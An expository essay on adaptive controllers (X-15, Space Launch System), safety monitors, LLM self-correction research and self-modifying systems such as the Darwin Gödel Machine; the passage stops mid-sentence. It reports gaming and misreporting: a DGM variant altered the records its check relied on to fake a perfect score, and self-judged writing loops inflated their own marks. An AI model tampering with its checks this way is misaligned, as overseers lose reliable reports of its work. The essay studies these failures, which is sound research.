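|---|---|
| 1:00 | An experiment's motor begins arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for a computer and instruments |
| 1:33–1:53 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre goes too far, and the nose starts drifting right |
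| 2:58 | Adams takes direct control of the small steering rockets |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 drives the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and his co-authors blame several failures. Managers hadn't required environmental tests of experimental equipment, and the arcing motor was on its first high-altitude flight. The aircraft wasn't designed to warn Adams that his controls and data might be unreliable, and ground control didn't warn him either. The ground team had erratic telemetry, readings that disagreed with radar, and Adams's reports of malfunctions, yet the flight controller told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Barshi and his co-authors think the flight would very likely have been recoverable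 if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions were clear.

Adams also had a very heavy workload and a poor display. His main attitude indicator had two modes, and he seems to have responded to the rarely used precision mode as if it were the normal one. He had no backup source of reliable information at high altitude. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original investigation named vertigo as a contributing factor. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation and found no evidence that disorientation affected his performance during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

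The adaptive controller contributed to the accident, though it didn't start it. Engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, and its design allowed a fault in the controller to interfere with the pilot's own control. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he took manual control, but he apparently forgot. Switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation, whose loads destroyed the aircraft. The aircraft broke up only 17 seconds after that oscillation began, the kind of interval Wiener worried about.

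In a 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky attributed a larger role to the controller. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, departed from its path near the top, and went into a spinning dive while the gains oscillated. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that accounted for the actuators' limits, the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller.

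That goes well beyond their evidence. They had no recorded flight data from the accident and chose the 80 per cent figure themselves as something the disturbance could have caused. Their simulation didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin. A better control law also wouldn't have fixed the display or made ground control abort the flight. The simulation does show that the old controller could have failed in roughly this way after a sudden loss of control power, and that a later design could have survived the same simulated fault.

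*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. This is mildly reassuring, though few crewed vehicles had carried such a system.

### Bounds, leaks and pauses

Capping the gain is the simplest remedy for drift, but choosing the cap requires some knowledge of the unknown a. In the simplified example, a cap of 20 is safe when a is 1. If a were 6, that cap would be slightly too high, because the two lags would make the aircraft unstable at any gain above about 19.6. If the cap were below a, the controller could never correct hard enough.

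Another remedy is to pause the updates while the measured error is small. Suppose the controller leaves k unchanged whenever the measured error is below 0.3, three times the typical noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, occasional large readings still trigger updates, but the drift falls from 0.1 to about 0.003 a second. The gain then takes about three hours to become dangerous, which is longer than many flights last. But the designer can no longer guarantee that x goes to zero, because errors below 0.3 no longer change the gain.

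A third remedy, known as leakage, keeps pulling the gain back towards a chosen value. If the gain loses 2 per cent of its distance from 3 every second, it settles at about 8 under the same noise, where the upward push of 0.1 equals the downward pull. Leakage also weakens the proof, which now establishes only that the error ends up small, not that it disappears.

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis flights to the Moon, uses both bounds and leakage, and adapts very little when the flight is going well. Its main controller follows a schedule of gains that engineers fixed before launch. An adaptive part multiplies that controller's output by a number that starts at 1, must stay between 0.5 and 2.0, and leaks back towards 1. The number rises when the rocket responds too sluggishly and falls when rapid oscillations appear. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System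 with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes how NASA checked this design.

Part of the assessment did not rely on the adaptation working correctly. Engineers asked what would happen if the multiplier took any value in its range, or varied within it in the worst possible way, while the rocket was otherwise normal. If the rocket stays stable even then, nobody has to predict what the adaptive part will do. Approving a range of settings in advance, which regulators also do for some medical software, is much easier than approving each setting as it arises.

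They also tried to prove that the adaptation helps, but here the mathematics covered less. The Lyapunov proof applies to a modified version of the algorithm, and to the parts that raise the multiplier and pull it back to 1. It doesn't cover the part that lowers the multiplier when oscillations appear, or account for actuator limits. NASA relied on simulation for the rest. The engineers devised 48 stress-test cases, such as badly wrong predictions of how the rocket bends. In other simulations, the adaptive part let the rocket tolerate an average of 5 decibels more error in gain, a factor of nearly 1.8, but slightly less delay. VanZwieten and her co-authors acknowledge that there could be failures nobody has thought to simulate.

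Flight tests followed the same cautious order. NASA first flew the algorithm on a piloted F/A-18 fighter, through more than 100 trajectories that mimicked the rocket's. *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode* (VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues) describes some of these tests, in which the algorithm suppressed an otherwise unstable vibration of the aircraft's structure. The controller first flew on the rocket in November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes the preparation for that flight. In April 2026 the rocket launched four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II, the programme's first crewed test flight (NASA, 2026). A successful launch is weak evidence that the adaptive part works, because that part is designed to do almost nothing on a normal flight.

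A controller that adjusts a single number between 0.5 and 2 changes far less than a neural network that keeps learning in use. Engineers can check the controller across that range, but they usually can't check every combination of a neural network's weights, because it may have millions of them.

### A backup that takes over at a boundary

When engineers can't check a controller's whole range, they can pair it with a simple controller whose range they can check. The complicated controller flies the aircraft while a monitor tracks the aircraft's state, x. If x crosses a set boundary, the monitor disconnects the complicated controller and hands over to the simple one, which is fixed and has its own proof. The complicated controller can revise itself in any way, as long as it can't alter the monitor, the simple controller or the switch between them.

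The boundary has to leave the backup enough room to recover the aircraft. If a = 1 again, we ignore the lags, and the actuators can't push harder than 10 in either direction, then even a full correction gives x' = x − 10. This reduces the error only if x is below 10. Beyond that, no controller can recover the aircraft. A boundary at 10 would be useless, because the switch takes time and the failing controller may be pushing the wrong way meanwhile.

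Suppose the boundary is 6. In the worst case, the failing controller pushes at its full strength of 10 in the wrong direction, so x' = x + 10, and the error grows from 6 to 10 in ln(20/16), or 0.22 seconds. The monitor has to detect the failure and switch controllers within that time. A boundary of 8 leaves only 0.11 seconds. A boundary of 3 leaves 0.43 seconds but will interrupt the adaptive controller more often when nothing is wrong. A human could hardly switch that quickly in any of these cases. If a might be as high as 5, the aircraft is beyond recovery once the error reaches 2, so even a boundary of 3 is too late.

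Adams could steer X-15-3 by hand as a backup, but taking manual control didn't disconnect the MH-96. He had to remember to do that himself during an emergency. An automatic switch would remove that step but still depend on a reliable measurement of x. In X-15-3, the electrical fault disturbed the instruments as well as the controls, so a monitor using the same data might have triggered the switch too late or when it shouldn't have. The monitor needs sensors and a power supply that don't fail along with the controller.

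## Language models that revise their own answers

A language model that checks its own writing has much the same weakness as a monitor that shares its controller's sensors, because the network that made the mistake also does the checking. Researchers can measure whether the checking still helps, because many test questions have known answers.

### Draft, critique, rewrite, stop

The usual loop has four steps. A program sends a request to the model and gets a draft. It sends the draft back and asks for a critique, then sends both back and asks for a new version. It repeats this until it reaches a fixed number of rounds or the critique finds nothing to change. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and only the text it receives is different each time. (Systems that make lasting changes to their code, memory or weights raise further problems.)

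*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The model's first draft adds them one at a time. The model then criticises the draft as slow, suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2, and rewrites the program to use it.

In this example, the same model wrote the program and the critique. One outside check is to run both versions with n = 10 and see whether each prints 55. The result doesn't depend on the model's judgment of its own work, though it doesn't show whether the code is easy to read. Calculators, search engines and people can also provide outside checks. A second copy of the model with a different prompt is more doubtful as an outside check, since it is likely to miss many of the same mistakes.

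Limiting revision to, say, four rounds removes the problem of the unknown settling time because it fixes when the last answer will arrive, but that answer may still be wrong.

### When another round helps

Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision. Let b be the chance that the round spoils a right answer, and c the chance that it mends a wrong one. The share of right answers afterwards is

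p' = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of questions right, spoils 5 per cent of its right answers and mends 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Then

p' = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.855 + 0.030 = 0.885

Revision makes the model less accurate, even though it is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right answer to a wrong one. The model started with nine right answers for every wrong one, so revision introduces more errors than it corrects.

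Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − p)c is greater than pb, which is the same as

p < c / (b + c)

The right-hand side is also the level that accuracy approaches after many rounds, because at that level the spoiled and mended answers balance. Here it is 0.30/0.35, or 0.857. The same reviser would help a model that started at 60 per cent:

| Rounds | Start 0.90, b = 0.05 | Start 0.60, b = 0.05 | Start 0.90, b = 0 |
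|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.930 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.749 | 0.951 |
| 5 | 0.862 | 0.827 | 0.983 |
| Many | 0.857 | 0.857 | 1.000 |

The last column describes a perfect outside check, so the model never revises a right answer. Real checks are imperfect. If a program's tests miss two of every ten faulty drafts, the model never revises those two, so one that starts with 90 per cent of its answers right can't get above 98 per cent.

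Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), using measures from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) of how well a language model keeps right answers and corrects wrong ones. They estimated b and c from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. Over five rounds, the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy of eight language models on eight sets of tasks. The derivation assumes that b and c stay constant across rounds and that the language model sees only its latest answer, but many real loops also show it earlier drafts and critiques. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real self-correction can be much more complicated.

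Individual answers keep changing after accuracy levels off. At 85.7 per cent accuracy, each further round on 1,000 questions turns about 43 right answers wrong and about 43 wrong answers right. An observer can therefore predict the total number of right answers very well, but not whether the answer to any particular question will survive the next round. In this model, as long as b and c are both above zero, no answer settles unless somebody stops the loop. In Putnam's trial-and-error machines, by contrast, every answer eventually settles, but nobody can calculate when.

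### From Self-Refine to trained self-correction

Madaan and colleagues tested their loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, allowing up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average. When the task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, ChatGPT's score rose from 44 to 67. Scores also depended on how specific the feedback was. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and 0 with none.

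Revising their own answers barely improved the models' results in mathematics. GPT-4's score rose from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1. In 94 per cent of cases, ChatGPT's critique was that everything looked good. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source flagged wrong answers.

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that unaided revision could do real damage. These are the percentages of right answers before revision and after one and two rounds:

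| Model and test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 2, school maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The GPT-4 and Llama 2 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4's first drop amounts to eight questions. The drop on the common-sense test is far too large to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues think it happened because the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option.

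Some earlier work had reported gains on the same tests, but Huang and colleagues found that it had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With this method, GPT-3.5's score in school maths rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent, because the loop left every right answer alone, making b zero. The method can't be used when the correct answers aren't already known.

They also re-examined the sentence-writing task from *Self-Refine*, where the prompts for revision had explained the task more fully than the prompt for the first draft. With a better first prompt, first drafts scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. At least part of the original gain had therefore come from the fuller instructions. A fair test of revision also has to give the alternative the same amount of computing. When they compared a debate between copies of a model with a simple vote among independent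 answers, using nine responses for each, voting got 88.2 per cent of school maths questions right and debate got 83.0.

Researchers then tried training models to revise. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on competition maths problems fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent when they asked it to correct any errors in its first attempt. Ordinary training methods mostly taught the model to leave its first answer unchanged. Training on a fixed collection of mistakes also made the model better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

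SCoRe trains a model in two stages. The first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, so that the model doesn't learn to treat both attempts the same way. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, with an equal penalty for the reverse. After training, accuracy was 60.0 per cent at the first attempt and 64.4 per cent at the second.

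Kumar and colleagues give the spoiled and mended answers as shares of all problems. Dividing them by the number of answers that were right or wrong to begin with gives b and c:

| | First attempt | Second attempt | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The paper's 15.6-point gain is the difference between the 11.2 points that revision lost before training and the 4.4 points it gained afterward, so a user who adds a round of revision to the trained model gains only 4.4 points. Kumar and his colleagues trained and tested a single round, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold for ten.

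### What reasoning models do

Reasoning models write out long workings, often including checks, before they answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used another language model to mark every place where the working reached an answer, and examined what followed. Across eight reasoning models and five sets of maths problems, over 90 per cent of the later passages confirmed the answer already reached, and usually fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

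An observer who can read a model's working can usually predict the final answer as soon as the first one appears. Oddly, the models checked their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones. Training on examples with plenty of checking helped, but mainly by improving the first answer.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less correction in DeepSeek-R1, where checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format. By contrast, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into the reasoning of openly available models and found that the models often recovered. These results are compatible because a model might have reasoned correctly without the inserted error, whereas its own error may come from the same weakness that stops it from noticing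 the error.

That may also be why strong models can be poor at correcting their mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models, a DeepSeek model that got 94 per cent of answers right, corrected 16.7 per cent of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 per cent. By the formula above, revision would help the DeepSeek model only if it made fewer than about 1.1 per cent of its right answers wrong. Three fairly old models aren't enough to establish a rule, but the arithmetic applies to any model that is nearly always right.

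The most favourable recent evidence comes from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They tested five models without any outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true, where finding an answer is hard but checking one is easy. They also used a demanding set of multiple-choice reasoning questions. For two of the models, the results as percentages of all questions were:

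| Model and task | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, formulas | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, formulas | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, multiple choice | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

The title of Huang's paper is therefore too sweeping for these models, at least on tasks where the model can check an answer step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5's multiple-choice results are more worrying for anyone who relies on single answers, because 26 per cent of its answers switched between right and wrong even though its accuracy barely changed.

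The same model played Codenames, a word game in which a player gives one clue for several words. When asked to reconsider, it replaced its clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. A revision rate that high is easy to monitor, and Stav and colleagues suggest treating it as a sign that the prompt or the task needs changing. They didn't test long-form writing or programming, and they expect the patterns to shift as models improve.

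### When the score rises and the essay doesn't

Essays have no answer key, so a loop that revises them needs some other measure of success, often a score from a language model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the same model writes and judges the essays.

The study used 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric, then rewrote it using its own comments, and did this five times. Human annotators with humanities backgrounds, three per essay, scored the essays against the same rubric without knowing which draft they were reading.

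With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human marks were rising by the end, so the effect isn't inevitable.

A model judge doesn't always inflate its marks. When GPT-3.5 marked each draft separately, without the history of the revision, its marks stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human marks also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, but it was clear when they saw the same number, even if that was only one. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Whatever the cause, a simple remedy is to give the drafts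 to a judge that hasn't followed the conversation.

They also describe a 2024 study, led by a different Pan, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement. The tweets became more toxic, according to simulated readers. The score may have measured engagement well but left out something people cared about.

No later study seems to have repeated the essay experiment with human markers, but several have looked at parts of the problem. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that models favour their own output and that self-refinement amplifies this bias, though larger models and accurate outside feedback reduce it. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a loop with no judge produced longer and longer answers, and the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40 per cent of comparisons. Answers improved more steadily when a judge could reject a rewrite and end the loop, so even a flawed judge can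 be better than none.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that the average score of 35 rejected papers by human authors rose from 5.66 to 6.02 after revision based on a model's reviews. A language model also gave the scores, so the increase could mean that the papers got better or only that they suited the reviewer better.

Model judges do better on narrow questions. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that after models revised research reports, the reports no longer met some criteria that the first drafts had met. Two annotators checked 30 such cases and agreed with the model judge at least 95 per cent of the time. It is much easier to judge whether a report still contains a required fact than whether an essay has depth. Someone who approves a first draft, asks for one change, and rereads only that part could also miss what the revision broke elsewhere.

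Training against a judge can widen the gap much further. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model was trained on its own verdicts on school maths problems. The share of answers it passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the inflation disappeared. As in the essay study, a writer optimised against a judge that it could satisfy without being right, but this experiment isn't a replication because it changed the model's weights.

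### Does longer reasoning make models less consistent?

Accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model that gets a question wrong would give the same wrong answer next time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by asking models the same questions at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. What they call error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. For a question whose answer is 100, four imaginary models might do this, with each alternative coming up half the time:

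| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 80 or 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 99 or 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For multiple-choice questions they used a related formula based on probabilities.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer, but this could be simply because harder questions take longer. To control for difficulty, they also compared attempts at the same question. Incoherence was much higher among the longer half of the attempts than the shorter half, with little difference in accuracy.

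Making a model reason for longer doesn't necessarily make it erratic. When the experimenters raised the amount of reasoning allowed, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may be a symptom of a model going wrong rather than the cause, so an operator could still use length as a warning.

Averaging independent attempts also helped, reducing variance in proportion to the number of attempts but leaving bias unchanged. This works for answers but rarely for actions, because repeating an action such as a payment repeats its effects.

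The wider conclusion drew more criticism. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objected that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one, and that the experiments wouldn't justify conclusions about future alignment whatever their results. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the incoherence measure groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

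The objection about the definition is right. In the table, the model that answers 99 or 101 gets the maximum score for incoherence, though most people would call it excellent. The objection about future AI also has merit, because exam questions and programming tasks give a model little occasion to pursue a goal of its own. Neither objection undermines the finding that errors are less consistent when attempts are naturally longer, at least for these models from 2025.

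Error-incoherence also does not measure how predictable a model is to a given observer. The 99-or-101 model has twice the incoherence of the 80-or-100 model, yet someone who has watched it can predict its next answer to within 2, while the other model's answers may be 20 apart. Variance alone is a closer measure of predictability, since low variance means that past answers to a question are a good guide to the next one. But it helps only an observer who has already seen the model answer the same question many times. Someone who asks a new question once, and has to act on the reply, needs to know how well the model does on questions of that kind, and how much of the answer would change if they asked the model to check it.

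## Systems that rewrite their own code, memory or weights

When a chatbot makes an answer worse by revising it, the damage usually ends with the conversation, because the network's weights stay the same. Other systems make lasting changes by editing the program that runs them, storing notes that guide later work, or retraining their own weights. One bad change can then affect everything they do afterwards, including how they make further changes.

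A program that can edit its own code with perfect precision can still be poor at identifying which edits to make. In the philosophical essay *Saving Machines From Themselves*, Suber (2002) expected machines to be in this position well before people. He thought a machine could probably work out how to enlarge its own memory, but would need a lot of trial and error to make itself tell funnier jokes. He considered this about as hazardous as trial and error in brain surgery.

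Much therefore depends on the acceptance test, the check that a change must pass before it takes effect. In Samuel's checkers program, new weights had to win a game before they were adopted. The strictest design requires a mathematical proof that the change will help. Working systems mostly rely on trials, many of which measure performance but not safety.

### Proof before change

The design that demands a proof is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the machine starts with one program that acts in the world, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. A utility function, u, defines how good a future is, for instance by adding up the rewards the machine can expect over the rest of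 its life. The machine then works like this:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that would change the machine's code.
2. It tries to prove that running switchprog now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs switchprog. Otherwise the search goes on.

Switchprog may rewrite anything, including the searcher. The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so it can't add an invalid step.

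Suppose the machine often adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and the searcher tests the formula n(n + 1)/2 from the *Self-Refine* example as a replacement. The formula is right for n = 1. If it is right for n, then adding the next number gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, so it is right for n + 1. The hardware axioms imply that the formula takes fewer steps for large n. If u rewards speed and the formula saves more time than the switch takes, the machine can complete its proof and change its code.

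The machine compares each rewrite with leaving its code as it is, which includes continuing to search, so it doesn't adopt the first small improvement it finds. Suppose a rewrite available now would bring a utility of 104, and the axioms imply that more searching would soon find one worth 110, minus 2 for the delay. Leaving the code alone is then worth 108, so the machine can't prove that the available rewrite is better. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its utility function, axioms and limited resources.

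An observer who can't predict the machine's next rewrite still knows that it will raise expected utility as the axioms describe it. But if the axioms are wrong about the world, or the utility function u leaves out something people care about, the machine can validly prove that it should make a harmful change. Wiener illustrated this problem with "The Monkey's Paw".

The machine also has to pass up good changes that it can't prove are useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and a real machine would run out of time before proving many others. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, because people can't do much either when no proof exists. That seems wrong, since engineers adopt useful changes without proof every day, after trying them out.

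### Trusting a successor

The sum formula is an easy case, because the new code gives the same answers as the old. A successor that makes its own decisions in situations nobody has listed is much harder to approve. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. It discusses how the first agent can trust the later ones to keep similar goals.

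Imagine a machine that acts only after proving that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system. To approve the successor without working through all its future decisions, the machine has to prove, for every action a:

If the system can prove that a is safe, then a is safe.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that a system can establish the statement "if this system can prove that an action is safe, then the action is safe" only if it can already prove that the action is safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't show its own proofs to be reliable except for statements it can already prove.

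Löb's argument is short. Let A stand for "a is safe", and use Gödel's method to construct a sentence S that means "If the system can prove S, then A." The system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then it is also provable that S is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Those two facts give a proof of A. So if S is provable, A is provable.
2. By the statement of trust, if A is provable, A is true. So if S is provable, A is true.
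3. That is exactly what S means, so the system has just proved S.
4. Since S is provable, and S holds, A follows.

This argument works for any statement A, so a system that trusted itself about everything could also prove "0 = 1".

So the machine has to prove each of its successor's actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. It could give the successor weaker rules of proof that it can show are reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a self-modifying machine can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. The Gödel machine may face the same difficulty when a rewrite leaves a proof searcher in place and the rewrite's value depends on what that searcher later accepts.

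Three papers offer partial answers. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act, making it a theorem-proving assistant. For a single machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements designed to avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers methods that make revisable estimates rather than proofs, and finds it plausible that such a method could trust itself.

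In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it has no preference for modifying that self. They first consider an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, both policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

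Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because an agent that has already settled every future decision isn't really trusting anyone. But an agent that decides as it goes along can choose badly. In their example, an agent presses a red or green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, green is worth 10(1 − q) and red is worth 5q. Whenever q is above 2/3 it presses red, although two greens would be better, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. They can prove trust for this kind of agent by assuming that such situations never arise, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

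### Trial before change

Most practical changes can't be proved helpful in advance. A new testing tool might help or hinder a coding program, depending on how the underlying model was trained. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced proofs with trials. Its system, the DGM, starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites this program, but the model's weights stay fixed.

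Each new agent comes from a parent in an archive. The DGM tends to pick parents that score well and have few working children, but any agent in the archive can be picked. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The DGM then tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well. A child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent, so its score mainly affects how often it has children.

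This leniency helped. The line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. Zhang and colleagues found that the agents improved less when they removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, and also when they kept the archive but had the original agent make all the changes.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. With 200 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 50 per cent is about 7 points, so chance can't explain the gain. Many of the improvements were fairly ordinary, such as replacing a single piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. The improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the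 first agent scored 19 per cent and the evolved one scored 59.5 per cent.

On the 50 tasks used to compare variants on a second benchmark, Polyglot, the first agent scored 14 per cent and the winner 38. On the full benchmark, they scored 14.2 and 30.7 per cent. A drop like the winner's tends to happen when people choose the highest of many noisy scores, although with 50 tasks it could also be chance.

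SWE-bench has since lost credibility. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rated the benchmark flawed. The DGM's gain is hard to attribute to leaked answers alone, because the same model powered the first and last agents, and the Polyglot scores also rose. But some variants may have been selected because they suited faulty tests.

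In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to fix a fault. In long sessions, the model sometimes made up the output of a tool it had not run. The DGM scored each variant on whether the logs showed this. One variant got the maximum score of 2 after only two modifications, but it still had the fault. It had changed the records the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. Another variant actually fixed part of the fault and scored 1.67.

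The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found this kind of cheating more common when the code was visible. Hiding it did not fully prevent the cheating, because the check relied on records that the agent itself produced. The archive kept every change, so people could read afterwards what the variant had done. The experiments ran in a sealed-off environment with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues report no sign of malicious behaviour.

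Later systems change both how agents are tested and which parts stay fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. Suppose one agent scores 40 per cent and its children score 41 and 42, while another scores 35 and its children score 50 and 52. The second agent looks like the better parent despite its lower score. Live-SWE-Agent (2025) rewrites its tools while working on a problem, which leaves a person little chance to inspect a change before it takes effect.

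The DGM couldn't alter how it chose parents or kept its archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the more recent Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. The more of itself a system can edit, the harder it is to keep the acceptance test out of its reach. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

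### Memory, tools and training

A trial that measures only performance can approve a change that makes a system less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for this in systems that modify their memory, tools, workflow or weights. In the memory test, a coding agent worked through programming problems for three rounds and wrote itself advice. In the workflow test, a search program rearranged the steps an agent follows so as to raise its coding score. The researchers then gave both agents requests for harmful code, and afterwards tried adding a cautionary instruction:

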